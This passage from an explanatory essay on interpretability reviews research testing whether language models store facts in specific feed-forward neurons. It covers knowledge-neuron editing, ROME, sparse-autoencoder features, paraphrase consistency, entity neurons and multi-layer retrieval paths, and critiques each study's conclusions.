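*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao et al., 2023) later compared editing methods on other models. It measured their reliability, which is how often an edited model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. The knowledge-neuron method scored between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and the set of facts. The 34.4% in BERT falls within that range.

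*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the better-known successor to knowledge-neuron editing. ROME changes the second weight matrix of one FFN in the middle of the model, without selecting individual neurons, so that the pattern representing a subject such as Ireland produces a new output. According to the paper, ROME's edits carry over to new phrasings and leave other subjects unchanged, whereas earlier methods, including knowledge-neuron editing, sacrificed one or the other.

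*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether ROME's success is evidence that FFNs store facts. The ROME paper had located facts by corrupting a prompt, restoring one internal state at a time and checking which restorations brought the answer back. Hase and colleagues compared how strongly this method linked a fact to a layer with how well edits to that layer worked. The strength of the link did not predict the success of the edits, which often worked in layers where the method had not located the fact.

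An edit can override an answer at many points between where a model stores a fact and its output, so a successful edit need not reveal where the fact is stored. The same reasoning applies to BERT's knowledge neurons, although Hase and colleagues did not test them. A failed edit is also inconclusive. A reliability of 1.66% shows that adding embeddings is a poor way to edit that model, but it does not show whether the neurons store anything.

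### Features instead of neurons

Single neurons may also be the wrong units to edit, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to separate them. It learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared such features with knowledge neurons in two versions of Google's Gemma-2, using PARAREL facts.

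Switching off the selected features lowered the probability of the right answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of switching off neurons. Those features came from the running sum after the FFN, which also includes what attention and earlier layers have added, so part of their advantage may not come from the FFN. But the effect of features taken from the FFN's own activity was within about 10% of theirs, which suggests that using features instead of neurons matters too. Switching off a feature means replacing the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, however, and any errors in the reconstruction could lower the probability further.

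For the erasure test, Chen and colleagues invented 1,500 private facts, such as social security numbers, and wrote six questions for each. They trained the models on these facts and then tried to erase them. The neuron method zeroed value slots, as in BERT. The feature method zeroed only the individual weights in the same matrices that mattered most to the selected features.

| Approximate score after erasure | Features | Neurons |
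|---|---|---|
| Private question no longer answered correctly | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Same, with the question rephrased | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated question still answered correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative change in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The neuron method did worst where privacy matters most. It blocked the original question about two times in three, but a rephrased question usually still got the private answer. This fits an earlier paper by the same group, *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which questioned whether a fact has one fixed set of neurons. The neuron method also left the models able to answer only about a fifth of unrelated questions, far more damage than the perplexities in BERT suggested. A likely reason, from a separate measurement, is that the neurons selected for five relations were active even when none of the input facts involved those relations.

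The comparison isn't a direct test of the neurons in BERT, because the researchers selected neurons with their own newer method. In addition, BERT learned Ireland's capital during its original training, while Gemma-2 learned the invented private numbers in a short round of extra training, and models may store these two kinds of fact differently.

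## How the claim fared in later tests

By 2024, the broader view that grew out of this work was known as the knowledge neuron thesis. It holds that language models recall facts from FFN weights that researchers can locate and edit. Of the five main tests of the thesis below, only the first used BERT, and it tested grammar instead of facts.

### Neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the 2022 search on BERT with the same attribution score and starting thresholds. They took their sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair ("Carl cures those horses", "Carl cures that horses"). They blanked out the determiner, so "those" was the word to be predicted, as "Dublin" is in a factual prompt. For each of 283 combinations of determiner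 and noun, they built 1,000 sentences and looked for neurons that scored highly across them.

A neuron in layer 9 qualified for every combination with "these" or "those", and a neuron in layer 10 qualified for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Setting the layer 9 (plural) neuron to zero made plural words less probable, including words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several", and made most singular words more probable. Like the neurons for facts, the neurons for grammar were in the top layers, and finding them took similar sharing thresholds (62% to 78% for six sets of grammar sentences, 52% to 81% for six PARAREL relations). By the standards of the 2022 paper, BERT has neurons for grammatical number in the same sense that it has knowledge neurons.

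The plural neuron scores highly for both "these" and "those", so it can't determine which one BERT predicts. Similarly, the two neurons shared by the facts about Ireland's and Azerbaijan's capitals can't determine whether BERT predicts Dublin or Baku.

Niu and colleagues also measured how often suppression changes BERT's choice, which the 2022 paper did not. Suppression changed the probabilities, but BERT's choices mostly stayed the same. On four sets of sentence pairs, BERT preferred the grammatical word 97% to 100% of the time before suppression and 94% to 97% afterwards. The largest fall was 5.2 percentage points.

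Niu et al. (2024) conclude, for three reasons, that feed-forward networks (FFNs) store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns are learned tendencies to produce certain tokens (words or pieces of words) in certain contexts. First, the search for knowledge neurons works as well for grammar as for facts. Second, suppressing the neurons seldom changes the model's choice, and editing them often fails too, as Yao et al. had found, so the rest of the model must determine the final choice. Third, zeroing the plural neuron also makes "scattered" less probable. "Scattered rioting" is grammatical, but "scattered" usually comes before a plural noun, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

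I don't think the full conclusion follows.

BERT learned both grammar and facts from text and must store both somewhere in its weights, so finding neurons that influence grammar isn't evidence against the claim that neurons store facts. It does show that a few influential neurons can be found for more than facts. The small number of overturned choices shows that the selected neurons don't determine the model's choices alone, but it is little evidence about the tens of thousands of other neurons, or about FFNs in general.

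The third reason is better, but it depends on what counts as knowledge. A record of which words go together could include the link between Ireland, "capital" and Dublin, but Niu and colleagues require more than that. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, name Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which the edit had not made false. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". An association stored in only one direction and under one wording would produce the same results, so they don't show that no association is stored. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these methods change something smaller and more tied to wording than a fact as people understand it.

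### Do paraphrases lead to the same neurons?

If a fact has its own neurons, different wordings of the fact should lead to the same ones. The 2022 method assumes this and discards neurons that don't recur across paraphrases. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen and colleagues left out this filter, found the neurons for each paraphrase separately and measured how much they overlapped. They used PARAREL facts and tested GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, all of which predict the next word.

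Their consistency score for a fact is

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons selected for more than one paraphrase}}{\text{number of neurons selected for any paraphrase}}.$$

Suppose three paraphrases of a fact lead to neurons {A, B, C}, {C, D, E} and {F, G, H}. Only one of the eight neurons, C, appears in more than one set, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. The fact still counts as consistent because the cut-off is 0.1. A stricter score that counts only neurons shared by all the paraphrases would be zero.

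Even by this lenient standard, 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B failed under all three attribution methods tested, including Dai and colleagues' own. The facts that passed averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

The score can mislead, though. If ten paraphrases each lead to the same four neurons plus ten others unique to each paraphrase, the score is 4/104, or about 0.04, and the fact fails, even though the four shared neurons would easily pass the 2022 filter. So the researchers' second experiment matters more. They erased the neurons found for one prompt, by setting the corresponding weights to zero, and tested whether the model could still answer the paraphrases.

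| | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that failed under all three methods | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Consistent facts: original prompt blocked | 55% | 33% | 28% |
| Consistent facts: paraphrases blocked | 47% | 34% | 30% |
| Inconsistent facts: original prompt blocked | 50% | 36% | 34% |
| Inconsistent facts: paraphrases blocked | 9% | 11% | 4% |

For consistent facts, erasure worked about as well on the paraphrases as on the original prompt. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B, it carried over to the paraphrases only about one time in eight. Erasing four strong shared neurons, as in the invented case, would have affected the paraphrases too, so most of these facts can't have such a shared set. Erasing the neurons of every paraphrase at once blocked 40% of the paraphrases, but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and left it answering only half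 of unrelated questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that for these facts the neurons are tied to the wording of the question rather than to the fact, and that attention selects which neurons become active. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for a prompt, the neurons linked to that prompt became less active, while the neurons linked to its paraphrases hardly changed. This result is consistent with attention selecting a stored entry, but also with attention passing along an answer computed earlier.

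One of their own results complicates the conclusion. When they chose neurons with a high average score across the paraphrases, with a penalty for variation, erasing those neurons blocked 30% of the paraphrases of inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B and raised perplexity by only 9%. Some neurons therefore matter across wordings even for these facts, perhaps because they score moderately on every paraphrase without reaching the cut-off on any of them. This selection method is similar to the 2022 filter, and its result suggests that pooling paraphrases was sensible.

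### Several sets of neurons for one fact

An earlier paper from the same group, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2023), offered a way to reconcile such results with the idea that neurons store facts. It described "degenerate" knowledge neurons, a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job. Suppressing either of two such neurons barely changes the probability of the answer, but suppressing both lowers it sharply. Their functions overlap only partly. Each may also serve other facts, so deleting one could impair the model's recall of those. The paper reported such pairs in multilingual models and in ordinary BERT and GPT-2. On this reading, two paraphrases can lead to different neurons because the model stores the fact more than once.

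*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from pairs of neurons to sets of any size. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's sets lowered the probability of the answer by 9.32% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60%. In the same comparison, suppressing part of what the earlier method found raised the probability by 0.8%, and suppressing all of it lowered the probability by 0.9%. These results cast doubt on the original pairs, at least in GPT-2.

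The larger sets are better evidence that GPT-2 has backups. But the researchers kept only sets that could support the answer on their own, so part of the pattern comes from the selection. Neurons that pass an answer along could also have backups, just as neurons that store it could. Defending the 2022 claim with backups also means giving up much of it, because if a fact can be stored in several overlapping sets, finding about four neurons for it shows only where one copy might be.

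### The same neurons for nearly every fact

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that knowledge neurons route information rather than store facts. The study covers the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a model about the size of BERT. Balogh had already identified 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as a kind of control system. Some are active on most ordinary text, and others become active mainly when the next word is hard to predict. Balogh then applied the 2022 attribution method to 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of those 20 belonged to the control group, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts, whereas neurons that stored particular facts should have differed between answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au" (the symbol for gold).

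Balogh then set each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero. The probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It increased for 17 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, and fell noticeably for only one. Balogh argues that these neurons push the model towards common words like "the", so removing them raises the probability of an answer that attention has already supplied. On this account, attribution "conflates *influence* with *storage*".

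That diagnosis is consistent with how the score is calculated, but the experimental result doesn't fit it well. A neuron gets a high positive score when zeroing it would lower the answer's probability, so zeroing 20 such neurons should not normally raise it. Interactions between the neurons could explain the result. Alternatively, Balogh may have ranked the scores by absolute value, though the ranking method isn't specified in the paper. The top 20 would then include neurons that lower the answer's probability, which the 2022 method never selects.

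The results are also opposite in direction to those in BERT, where suppressing the neurons lowered the answer's probability and facts with different relations rarely shared neurons. Balogh does not settle whether BERT's neurons store facts or route them.

Balogh also tested more directly where GPT-2 Small stores facts, by reading the combined output of the last layer's other neurons, about 3,040, as a prediction in its own right. The right answer was in the top ten for 18 of 160 prompts, mostly where the context left few options, and for none of the 15 capitals. "Paris" ranked 6,092nd as the capital of France. So the last layer probably doesn't supply capitals through any of its neurons. Earlier layers still could, and ROME's evidence for FFN storage came from middle layers.

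### Neurons for entities

The next study found single neurons with strikingly specific effects, but tied to people and places instead of facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, reversed the 2022 design. Dai and colleagues kept the fact fixed and varied the wording. Yona and colleagues kept the entity fixed and varied what the prompt asked about it ("The origin of Donald Trump", "The role of Donald Trump"). At the last token of the name they measured how far each neuron's activation stood above or below its usual level, and ranked the neurons by

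$$S = \frac{(\text{mean across prompts})^2}{\text{standard deviation across prompts}}.$$

A neuron ranks high if it responds strongly and consistently to the entity. The score doesn't use the answer's probability, so any later effect on answers isn't a by-product of how the neurons were selected.

The main model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and the test set had 200 well-known entities. For 99% of them, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. The researchers multiplied each neuron's activation by factors as low as −3. A factor of −3 reverses the neuron's output and triples it, which is a harsher change than setting it to zero. In the test on Barack Obama's neuron, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was selective in this way for 131 of the 200 entities.

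They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving that position an average of many entities' representations, and switching on one entity's neurons, usually just the top one. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer returned to the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neurons. The researchers chose the strength of the activation separately for each entity, which somewhat inflates the result.

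This partly answers Christiano's doubt about whether individual neurons would have such specific roles, since in at least one model they seem to. But Obama's neuron affects the model's answers about his spouse, birthplace and party, so it can't store any one of those facts separately from the others. Yona and colleagues call such neurons "access points". They are also in early layers at the entity's name, which the 2022 search didn't cover.

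The neurons may be less tied to identity than they seem. Misspellings of "Barack Obama" mostly led to the same neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. But in the published list, Troy shares its neuron with Helen of Troy, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers took their measurements at that word.

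Results were weaker in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppression was selective for 40 of the 200 entities, and activating the neurons restored answers for only five of those 40. The best result outside the Qwen family was in OLMo-7B, where activation restored answers for 23 of 37 entities.

### Several layers and alternative routes

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested which whole layers must process an entity's name before the model can give the answer. The tests used 2,000 factual prompts that LLaMA 3.1 8B answered correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B answered correctly.

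In one example, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the answer is "German". The researchers first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the representation of "Angela Merkel" without losing the answer. Then they looked for layers up to that point that they could skip. At each skipped layer, they substituted the activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", that layer's processing of Merkel's name wasn't necessary for the answer.

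The layers that remained form a path, which averaged 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as a step. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into later layers, they found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended deeper in the model. The true percentages could be higher, because the search took the biggest possible skip at each step and didn't try every combination. They don't know whether the models ever use the alternative paths when nobody intervenes.

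They infer that models store facts across several layers. The finding counts against the idea that a single layer is enough to retrieve a fact, and it could explain the mismatch that Hase et al. found between where tracing locates a fact and where edits work. But as the researchers acknowledge, a layer may be necessary because it pieces a name together or puts information into a usable form. Needing six layers to retrieve a fact therefore doesn't show that each one stores part of it.

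A single neuron can matter for an entity even though recall takes several layers. A neuron in layer 2 might help mark a position as being about Merkel, later layers might use that mark to retrieve "German", and attention might then copy it to the end of the prompt. Disrupting the neuron disrupts the first step, and replacing a later layer's input disrupts another. Switching on an entity's neuron could restore an answer only if later layers completed the recall.

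The alternative routes are harder to reconcile with the single-neuron results, since a model with a second route to a fact might be expected to recall it even after losing one neuron. But the model may not normally use that route, and reversing a neuron's output sends a misleading signal to every later layer instead of just removing a helpful one. The two studies also found their clearest effects in different models. Yona and colleagues' best results came from Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues didn't test. Single neurons had weaker effects in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, where most facts had a second route, as one would expect if those models have more ways to reach the same answer.
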